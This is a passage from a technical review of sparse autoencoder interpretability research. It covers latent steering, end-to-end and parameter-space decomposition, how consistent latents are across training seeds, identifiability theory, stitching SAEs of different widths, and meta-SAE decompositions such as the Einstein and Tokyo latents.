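The reply helps the causal view by showing that it takes little computation to find the latents that pass the test. But it also raises a difficulty, because if only these latents are features, most of an early layer's latents are disqualified, and this seems wrong. A latent that detects "primary" may be essential to the computation of later layers without directly promoting any word. The criterion probably needs to count effects on later activations as well as on the text.

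Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that better labels can largely replace the output score as a way to choose latents. They matched Gemma Scope latents to user-assigned tags, such as "baseball", on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. Latents with these labels steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. They also used the output score to select latents, but leaving it out made little difference. Even with their old labels, the latents their method picked steered better than random ones. This suggests that latents that closely track a topic also tend to make the model write about it.

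This suggests that much of what AxBench recorded as failed steering was due to bad labelling. It doesn't directly contradict Arad and colleagues, whose input score measures overlap between tokens, not how well a latent tracks a topic. Jørgensen and Hansen also saw the judge give a concept rating of 0 to answers that were about the concept. Still, they call steering "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for practical use.

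Steering with several latents at once again raises the problem of which ones to choose. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more of the top-ranked latents didn't consistently help. Replacing the lower-ranked half of a selection with random latents of similar rank sometimes improved the results.

A latent can have the right effect for a trivial reason. Lin and colleagues give the example of a latent that makes a model reconsider its reasoning. It might represent uncertainty, or it might just make the word "Wait" more likely, which then leads the model to reconsider. They also examined latents that other researchers had used to block jailbreaks and found that most of the effective ones responded to position in the prompt, not to harmful intent. Naming these latents after their effect would give the wrong idea of how they block jailbreaks.

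### Training dictionaries on effects

If effects are what matter, it makes sense to train the dictionary on them in the first place. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and compare its output probabilities ŷ with the original probabilities y. The loss is

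KL(ŷ, y) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. The network's own weights stay fixed. Training no longer rewards the SAE for reconstructing parts of the activation that don't affect the output.

One danger is that the SAE could get the right output by the wrong route, sending the later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version with an extra term for reconstruction error in all the later layers. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

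| Training | Active latents (L0) | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

More than half of the latents that an ordinary SAE activates are therefore unnecessary for predicting the output this well. The worry about routes was justified, since the purely end-to-end SAE reconstructed later activations much worse than the ordinary one, though the version with the extra term largely avoided this. Its latents were at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones. Both end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

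End-to-end training still leaves an incentive to combine features. A "blue square" latent and separate "blue" and "square" latents produce the same output, so the KL term is zero for both. The sparsity penalty therefore still favours the combined latent. Training on effects helps exclude directions that don't affect the output, but it doesn't by itself find the right way to divide the remaining directions into features.

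Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep the link to the output but add intermediate targets. They train the last layer's code to reproduce the model's output, then work backwards, training each earlier layer's code to predict the next layer's code. Across eight models, this produced closer links between latents in neighbouring layers than seven other methods did. Since the training rewards such links directly, Kaneko and colleagues rely more on their intervention and ablation tests. They also compare steering methods at strengths that shift the output probabilities equally, which is fairer than using the same α for each.

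### Units in the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the network's weights instead of its activations. A group that included Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq proposed it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They split the weights into a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be necessary for any given input. A component is unnecessary for an input if removing it barely changes the output, so the definition of a unit already involves an intervention.

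This could help with the two networks that an ordinary SAE can't distinguish. One reads colour and shape separately, and the other looks up each combination in a table. Their later weights differ, so a parameter decomposition could find separate components for colour and shape in the first network and one component for each combination in the second.

So far this is promising but largely unproven for language models. The 2025 experiments used small networks with known mechanisms, and the method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey reduced these problems in a later version, which removes random amounts of supposedly unnecessary components during training to check that they are unnecessary. Researchers still have to decide how to balance having few components against having simple ones, much as they choose λ for an SAE.

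### What a well-controlled result establishes

Steering experiments need a comparison, because disturbing a model in any direction can change its behaviour. When Lin and colleagues steered a reasoning model with latents that respond to a broad stretch of context, its accuracy on maths problems rose by 4.6 percentage points, but steering with random latents raised it by 3.6 points.

Suppose a team adds αdᵢ at one layer, and a behaviour becomes more common than it does with other directions that disturb the output equally, while the text stays coherent. The team has shown that, in this model and at this layer, moving the activation along dᵢ makes the behaviour more likely on prompts like those tested, for strengths in the tested range. If the team tested only ten times the latent's normal maximum, the claim is limited to that strength, and the team would need further experiments to extend it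 to the values the latent has on ordinary text.

If ablating the latent also makes the behaviour less common, the team has shown that the model relied on the latent's contribution for some of that behaviour on those prompts. The result may not carry over to prompts where another latent can do the same job, or where this one is inactive. If the label correctly predicted the effect before the experiment, that is good evidence for the label on those prompts. All of this can be true of a direction that combines several of the network's features, and of many other directions in the same model.

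## Does retraining return the same latents?

Uniqueness is the easiest part of the canonical claim to test, because anyone with enough computing power can train a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed. If the two SAEs disagree, they may have learned different dictionaries, or they may have learned the same dictionary but activate different latents on the same input. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a dictionary determines the code for each activation and whether the data determine the dictionary.

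### When a dictionary determines the code

A set of directions is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with at least one nonzero weight, equals zero. The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set. In the toy SAE, no two of the three directions are dependent, but 3d₁ + 4d₂ − 5d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3.

If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two exact codes with m or fewer active latents, for the same reason as under Peng and colleagues' condition. The toy dictionary therefore guarantees a unique code only when a single latent is active.

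Calculating the spark of a large dictionary would take far too long, because there are so many sets of directions to check. *Mutual coherence*, written μ, is much easier. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, and it gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose a weighted sum of s directions comes to zero, and call the direction with the largest weight d₁. The other s − 1 directions have to cancel it. None of them has a larger weight than d₁, and at most a fraction μ of each lies along d₁, so they can cancel it only if (s − 1)μ is at least 1. This means that

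spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

At a coherence of 0.1, the spark is at least 11, which guarantees unique codes for up to 5 active latents. Typical SAEs have an L0 of 40 or more, and a guarantee for 40 active latents would require a coherence below about 0.013. But the coherence of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions is at least 0.035 (the Welch bound), so this method can't guarantee unique codes for more than 14 active latents in a dictionary of that size.

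Trained dictionaries are probably much worse. Nelson and colleagues cite Zhu and others, who found that SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite directions, because a latent's value can't be negative. One such pair brings the coherence close to 1, and the guarantee then covers only one active latent.

Codes can be unique even when the coherence bound does not guarantee it, because the bound depends only on the two directions in the dictionary that are closest to parallel. If someone picked 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions at random, the coherence would be about 0.2, and the bound would guarantee uniqueness only for codes with at most two active latents. Yet any 768 of those directions would almost certainly be linearly independent, so exact codes would be unique for up to 384 active latents.

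The spark can also overstate how unique a code is, because it only rules out different sparse codes that give exactly the same reconstruction. SAEs reconstruct activations approximately, so two quite different codes can fit an activation equally well without either being exact.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that agreement between training runs should be a standard test of SAEs, and they adapt a theorem about when to expect it. Take two dictionaries of the same width K, both with a high enough spark to make codes with k active latents unique. Suppose that both reconstruct the data exactly with at most k active latents, and that the data contain a suitable set of

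k × C(K, k)²

activations, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of K. The two dictionaries must then be the same, apart from the order and scaling of their directions.

For a width of 16,384 and 40 active latents, this number has 243 digits. Much less data may be enough, though. In one of their synthetic tests, with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800, but TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 from only 50,000 activations. (ReLU SAEs reached 0.63.)

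The theorem's requirement of exact reconstruction is a bigger obstacle. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the theorem's conditions, since it fixes the number of active latents and rewards low error. But SAEs trained on language models usually leave a tenth or more of the variance unexplained. The theorem makes it plausible that runs could agree, though finding out whether they do still requires training SAEs and comparing them.

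### What happens with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random initialization differed. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched the encoder rows and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

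By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested this share would not fall to zero with more seeds.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where it was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. So a single training run can miss latents that a person would find meaningful, and a latent with a good label may not reappear in another run.

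Song and colleagues report much higher agreement, with a score of 0.80 for their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, which seems hard to reconcile with 42%. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found fairly high agreement in the largest of these experiments. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent in one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the other 95.

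| | SAE | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Share of latents with encoder and decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 latents | The same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,384 latents | Average decoder cosine of matched latents | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Average chance of a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 0.75 |

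These results come from different measures. If half the matched pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.78, but only 50% of the latents would pass a cutoff of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match, while the other two scores use only the decoder. Still, these differences in scoring probably don't explain the entire gap, because about 83% of the matched pairs in Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs had a cosine similarity above 0.58.

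The SAEs differed too. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, so the other two teams' narrower SAEs would tend to agree more. Agreement also fell when they allowed more latents to be active, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. Song and colleagues tried several training settings and reported those with the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is closer to the best an SAE can achieve than to what a researcher would get by default.

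Results conflict on whether TopK or ReLU SAEs learn more consistent latents when retrained. Song and colleagues found more agreement among TopK SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found more among ReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their ReLU SAE, with 62 latents active on average, 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable. In their TopK SAE, with 64 active, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable, but this SAE explained 89% of the variance, compared with 83% for ReLU. Song and colleagues' result may differ because their ReLU SAE had many rarely active latents with poor matches, which lowered its average, but nobody seems to have tested this.

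With more training, separate runs share more of their latents, but apparently not all of them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data instead of the seed. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of the latents matched under a strict criterion. At 5 million tokens, only 2% did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its latents stabilize. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

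Common latents are the most reproducible. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. People who believe in a canonical set would expect this, since an SAE is trained on more examples of common features. But Paulo and Belrose also found a fair number of unmatched latents that were active more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs.

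Even latents with closely matching decoder directions may have different effects when ablated, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also compares the effects of matched latents.

### Unstable latents in recurring subspaces

To test whether the tenth of an SAE's latents that almost never reappear are important, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of these unstable latents and of stable ones from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than made up for the unstable ones being active less than half as often. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect on the explained variance and the model's prediction of the next token.

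Stable and unstable latents also tend to represent different things. A language model that wrote explanations for the latents used the word "substring" in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. It used "phrase" in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. So the unstable latents are more often about spelling, punctuation or fragments of words. Someone studying a model's general knowledge might reasonably ignore them, but these results are averages over ordinary text, and an unstable latent could still matter a lot on the few inputs where it is active.

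Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents from different runs occupy the same part of the activation space. This is close to a direct test of the view that the real units are subspaces, because only the seed varies. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable decoder directions also accounted well for the unstable directions of other SAEs. A classifier trained to tell one SAE's unstable directions from the rest worked about as well on another SAE.

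So the disagreement between runs has some structure, but the shared region is large. By the measure they used, the unstable directions filled 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 80% for stable directions. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance. In the weekday circle, by contrast, the latents can turn within a single plane.

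Gerasimov and colleagues showed the mechanism more clearly with synthetic activations in 32 dimensions, made from 100 known features. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, and many different sets of directions can describe the part of an activation that lies in the plane.

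They don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way, but they show that researchers can avoid many unstable latents by training several SAEs, pooling the latents, and building a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After a little more training, the new SAE explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one. But that training also made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

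### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

These experiments all compare dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues argue that the codes should agree too. They call an SAE design *identifiable* if independent runs with unlimited data would learn nearly the same dictionary and assign nearly the same code to each activation, apart from differences in the latents' order and signs. The definition doesn't refer to the network's true features, so researchers can measure how close a design comes to meeting it by training several SAEs and comparing them.

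They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder with at most k active latents, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. Their construction is easy to follow for k = 2. Suppose that a dictionary contains these four directions:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5, (1, 2)/√5

The activation (3, 3) is three times the sum of the left-hand pair and also √5 times the sum of the right-hand pair. Two SAEs could share this dictionary and still have no active latents in common on this input. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them.

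To exclude ties of this kind, Nelson and colleagues start from a condition in signal processing called the *restricted isometry property*. It requires that, for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z. In other words, decoding a sparse code roughly preserves its length, so no small group of directions can nearly cancel out. Unlike the spark, this also limits near ties. But nobody can check it for a real SAE, because it covers every possible combination of latents.

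Their *approximate* version covers only combinations that come up in the data. Take any two inputs and pool the latents that are active on either. The condition then has to hold for every code that uses only the pooled latents. Suppose that z and z′ both use combinations that occur in the data and both reconstruct an activation with an error of at most ε. Then Dz and Dz′ differ by at most 2ε, and it follows that

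‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Accurate codes therefore have to be close to each other. Nelson and colleagues extend the argument to two separately trained SAEs. If both satisfy the approximate condition, reconstruct accurately enough and see sufficiently varied combinations of latents, then their dictionaries and codes nearly match, and the differences shrink to zero as the error does. (When they later checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it.)

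"Accurately enough" is a strict requirement. For activations of length 1 and 40 active latents, their formula allows an error of at most about 0.007, while the typical error of their ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia 160M was about 0.4. The theorem helps explain what makes runs agree, but it doesn't guarantee that current SAEs will agree.

They tried three changes to the TopK design. The first version lets latents have negative values, so that one latent can do the work of two opposite ones. Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the approximate condition. A further version replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. On synthetic data with randomly chosen directions, all three changes together worked almost perfectly, raising the average cosine similarity between dictionaries from 0.61 to above 0.99. The results on Pythia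 160M, with 4,096 latents, were less impressive:

| Version | Squared error | Overlap of active latents | Dictionary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With the penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With the penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. With 40 active in each, the TopK figure means two runs shared only about 23 for a typical token, even though their dictionaries had a cosine similarity of 0.81. Stable dictionaries can therefore come with unstable codes in practice. Allowing negative values raised the number of shared latents to about 31.

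No version beat TopK on all three measures. The first two changes made runs agree more but reconstruct slightly worse, while the five-step encoder reconstructed best but its runs agreed least. By another measure, the distance between matched codes, all three versions did better than TopK on Pythia. The penalty lowered the overlap compared with allowing negative values alone, though it raised the overlap on DINOv2, an image model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training has trouble finding the best solution, since the five-step encoder did so well on synthetic data.

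### Training for agreement

Another approach gives the SAE less freedom. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the Matryoshka design by making each latent its own level. Training rewards good reconstruction from the first latent alone, the first two, and so on, which should put the most useful latents first in every run.

They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of directions with a high enough spark, the best solution consists of those directions in order of frequency. The spark condition already makes the dictionary unique apart from the order, and the new loss fixes the order. But the Hungarian algorithm ignores order when it matches latents, so fixing the order can't by itself make matched latents more similar. Any gain in similarity must come from the new loss leading training to better directions.

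In a toy test with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the ordered SAEs matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, roughly the first thousand of 4,096 latents in the order agreed better between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The share counts only live latents, though, and the penalty left most latents dead. In the version with 40 active latents, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from fewer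 than about 330 to about 600.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would have learned similar latents, though they didn't train one. If they are right, much of the disagreement between ordinary SAEs may come from dictionaries that are too wide for the data or the model. Jedryszek and Crook also found that, among latents with a valid explanation, steering succeeded in 13% of attempts with the penalty and 6% without it.

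### From agreement to uniqueness

Disagreement between runs counts against treating the latents of any one SAE as the network's canonical features. If two SAEs with the same settings and similar losses learn different latents, at most one of them can be entirely right, and we can't tell which from their training. This doubt applies to about 70% of the latents in the Llama SAEs.

Disagreement between seeds is weaker evidence that the network has no canonical features. In the synthetic experiment with 20 features in a plane, the features existed by construction, but SAEs with different seeds still learned different latents. Surplus latents can also make dictionaries differ. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 features, the latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with them, but the two full dictionaries had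 only 0.77 with each other. The SAEs had recovered nearly all the true features and differed mainly in their spare latents.

Counting only the latents that keep reappearing as features is more plausible than counting every latent in a dictionary, but agreement between runs can also come from a bias that the runs share. In the coloured shapes example, training pushes every SAE with nine latents towards the nine combinations, so retraining could return the "blue square" latent every time even if the network represents colour and shape separately. A latent with a hole caused by absorption could be equally reproducible.

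In the toy test by Wang, Quach and colleagues, ordinary SAEs shared some of their errors. Their average cosine similarity was 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true features. If their errors had been unrelated, they should have resembled the true features more than one another, as the ordered SAEs did (0.81 with the true features, 0.66 with one another). Judging the ordinary SAEs by their agreement alone would overestimate how much they had recovered.

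SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope did. Other researchers had matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depend on the shared seed.

A control by Gerasimov and colleagues is the best evidence that agreement reflects more than the method. When they repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many of the latents still had convincing automatic explanations. The stable latents in the trained model must therefore depend on something the model learned. They could still represent frequent combinations of features, since an SAE can only learn "blue square" reliably from a network that represents both blue and square.

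## Do larger dictionaries complete the list, and can latents be divided?

Retraining an SAE at the same width tests uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths. If a wider SAE has latents for something a narrower one misses, the narrower one is incomplete. If the wider SAE's latents are combinations of simpler ones, they may not be atomic.

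### Moving latents between SAEs

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. The average number of active latents was similar in all eight, between 35 and 44. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so an experimenter can add a latent from one SAE to another. Leask and colleagues call this *stitching*. The transferred latent keeps its encoder row and decoder direction, and the experimenter measures the change in squared error. If the error falls, the latent added information that the receiving SAE was missing. If it rises, the receiving SAE probably had most of that information already and now counts it twice.

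In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask added each latent from the SAE with 1,536 latents in turn to the one with 768. The effect depended largely on the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the closest decoder direction in the smaller SAE. They called a latent *novel* if this similarity was at most 0.7, and a *reconstruction latent* if it was higher.

| | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
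|---|---|---|
| 657 novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| 879 reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

The smaller SAE had no good substitute for one novel latent, which was active on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE was active on words like "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity to the novel latent was only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

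Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between it and the larger SAE. This also increased the number of active latents, which usually lowers the error by itself.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents from the two SAEs whose similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group from the smaller SAE for its counterpart from the larger one. Most swaps slightly raised the error when made on their own, but almost all reduced the number of active latents. By adding the novel latents first and then making the swaps, they could gradually turn each SAE into the next larger one, from 768 latents up to 12,288.

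### What the threshold measures

Bussmann and Leask called the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but a short calculation shows why it works. Let r be the part of an activation that the smaller SAE misses, and suppose that a new latent would add zd, where z is its value and d its direction. Adding it changes the squared error by

‖r − zd‖² − ‖r‖² = z² − 2z(r · d).

This is negative only if r · d is more than z/2, so the latent helps only when the smaller SAE misses more than half of what the latent would add. Suppose that zd is in the activation, and that the smaller SAE represents it as well as it can with a single direction whose cosine similarity to d is c. The smaller SAE then misses z(1 − c²) along d, which is more than z/2 only if c is below about 0.71.

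For Gemma, Leask and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.4 separated the two groups better. One possible reason is that the smaller Gemma SAE was covering many of the new latents with several of its own. If three perpendicular latents in the smaller SAE each have a cosine similarity of c to a new latent, together they leave z(1 − 3c²), and the break-even point falls to 0.41.

This also means that a "novel" latent may contain nothing new. A latent for "small blue square" that combines three perpendicular properties equally has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to each of them. It would count as novel under the GPT-2 threshold even if the smaller SAE already had a latent for each property. But adding such a latent would raise the error, which happened with only 29 of the 657 novel latents, so most of them must have supplied something the smaller SAE lacked.

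Some latents that seem new in a larger SAE could come from retraining rather than from the extra width. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so only about 6% would count as novel, far below the 43% in the comparison of 1,536 latents with 768. Retraining could produce a much larger share of novel latents in very wide SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose found that two Llama SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%, though by a stricter standard. A latent that appears only because of a new seed would still show that the first SAE was incomplete, provided that adding it lowers the error, but it would not show that finding it required a wider dictionary.

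### Does the list come to an end?

People who believe in canonical features already expect small dictionaries to be incomplete. It would be a bigger problem for their view if new features kept appearing at every width. In the GPT-2 results, the gains shrink as dictionaries grow but don't clearly stop. The first doubling added 768 latents and reduced the error by 18%, while the last added 49,152 and reduced it by about 6%. A finite list with many rare features would produce this pattern, but so would latents that keep dividing the same features more finely.

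The network used at least some of the information missing from the narrow SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with a reconstruction, the 768-latent SAE preserved 91.5% of the model's predictive performance, measured against setting the activations to zero, and the widest SAE preserved 98.0%. But when the team classified text using the single best latent, the effect of width depended on the dataset.

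*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested whether the list ends in networks where the task limits the number of meaningful features. The networks had 64 hidden neurons and learned three parity tasks, each of which was to decide whether a set of four bits contains an odd number of ones. The dictionaries ranged from half as many latents as neurons to 16 times as many. As the dictionary grew, the measured number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01. The list can therefore end, but a researcher who chose too weak a penalty wouldn't see that.

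Levelling off would be harder to recognise in a language model, where some concepts may fill curves. Doubling the ring of seven latents around a circle to 14 would lower the average squared error from 0.064 to 0.017, but the extra latents would represent no new concept. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers whether this could lead larger SAEs to keep using new latents on manifolds and leave rare features undiscovered. A larger dictionary could then have a lower error without being much closer to a complete list of features.

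Bussmann and Leask also built "Frankenstein SAEs" by starting with the narrowest SAE and adding every latent from the wider ones that had no close match so far. After they retrained the decoder, a version with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison can't show whether the widest SAE was missing information that the smaller ones captured, because the Frankenstein SAEs also used far more latents at once. A version with about 10,500 latents used 110 on average, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width.

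### An SAE for the decoder directions

Stitching also gave the first hint that latents in wide SAEs are combinations. Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations more systematically, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, which treats the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE as its data. It approximates each direction dᵢ as

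dᵢ ≈ u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + u₃m₃ + … + b

where the m's are the directions of the *meta-latents*, the u's are their strengths (mostly zero), and b is an offset. The meta-SAE never sees GPT-2's activations.

The meta-SAE decomposed the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE using 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active per direction. Each meta-latent therefore contributed to about 85 latents on average. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

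To test whether the decompositions made sense, GPT-4o-mini was used to describe what activates each latent, and then what the latents that share a meta-latent have in common. For each of 1,000 latents, it was then given the descriptions of that latent's active meta-latents and had to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

This shows that meta-latents carry recognisable information about a latent. But the test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents. Someone could pick out "Einstein" from "German" and "scientist" if the other options were about rugby, commas, Android and tax law, whether or not the network builds Einstein from those two concepts. A meta-latent's description also partly reflects the latent it is used to predict, although with about 85 latents per meta-latent, this probably helps little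 in identifying the right one.

### What Einstein is made of

The best-known decomposition is of a latent that is active on references to Albert Einstein. Six meta-latents are active on this latent. The table compares them with the latents whose directions are closest to the Einstein latent's, both in an SAE with 3,072 latents and in the original SAE. The first column gives strengths, and the others give cosine similarities.

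| Meta-latents | Closest in the 3,072-latent SAE | Closest in the same SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists (0.31) | Economics, maths or physics (0.39) | "Physics" (0.50) |
| Prominent figures (0.30) | Science and scientists (0.39) | Famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) |
| Space and astronomy (0.25) | Prominent figures (0.37) | "Astronomer" (0.47) |
| German names, places and words (0.21) | Germany or Germans (0.31) | Edison (0.47) |
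| Electricity and energy (0.20) | Astronomical terms (0.30) | Famous writers and philosophers (0.45) |
| Words starting with a capital E (0.19) | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations (0.29) | "Scientist" (0.43) |

The team's explanation is that Einstein is always German, a scientist and famous, so a single latent that adds all three is the sparsest way to reconstruct a mention of him. This fits the conditions that Dorrell derived for an optimal dictionary, under which a "scientist" latent can't be active every time an Einstein latent is. The dictionary has to divide the information between them differently, for example by having the Einstein latent also encode "scientist".

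The last meta-latent, for words starting with E, is perhaps the most convincing part of the "Einstein" latent, though it is the least interesting fact about Einstein. The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied had a similar part, the direction for "starts with S", which Gemma used to spell the word. An "Einstein" latent that also carries the letter E would be another example of a word's latent including its first letter.

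The middle column shows that an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents learns latents much like the meta-SAE's. Leask and colleagues confirmed this by replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from a smaller ordinary SAE and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in larger SAEs are compositions of latents from smaller ones.

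The two methods can break latents into similar-looking components but still group those latents quite differently. Earlier work for the paper linked latents in the wide SAE if they shared a meta-latent, and separately linked them if they were similar to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only about 29% of the links appeared under both methods.

### Making Tokyo speak French

If meta-latents are real parts of a concept, it should be possible to change one without changing the others. The team tried this in 2024 with facts about cities. GPT-2's wide SAE has one latent for Tokyo, which decomposes into four meta-latents, and one for Paris, which decomposes into five. The team prompted GPT-2 Small for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency. Since the model is bad at writing out such facts, they looked at the log-probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

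The table shows the log-probability of the right answer for Tokyo minus that of the right answer for Paris. A positive number means the model gave Tokyo's answer the higher probability.

| Fact | No change | Tokyo latent replaced with Paris latent | Meta-latents edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (Japan or France) | 5.8 | −9.3 | 1.0 |
| Language (Japanese or French) | 6.8 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
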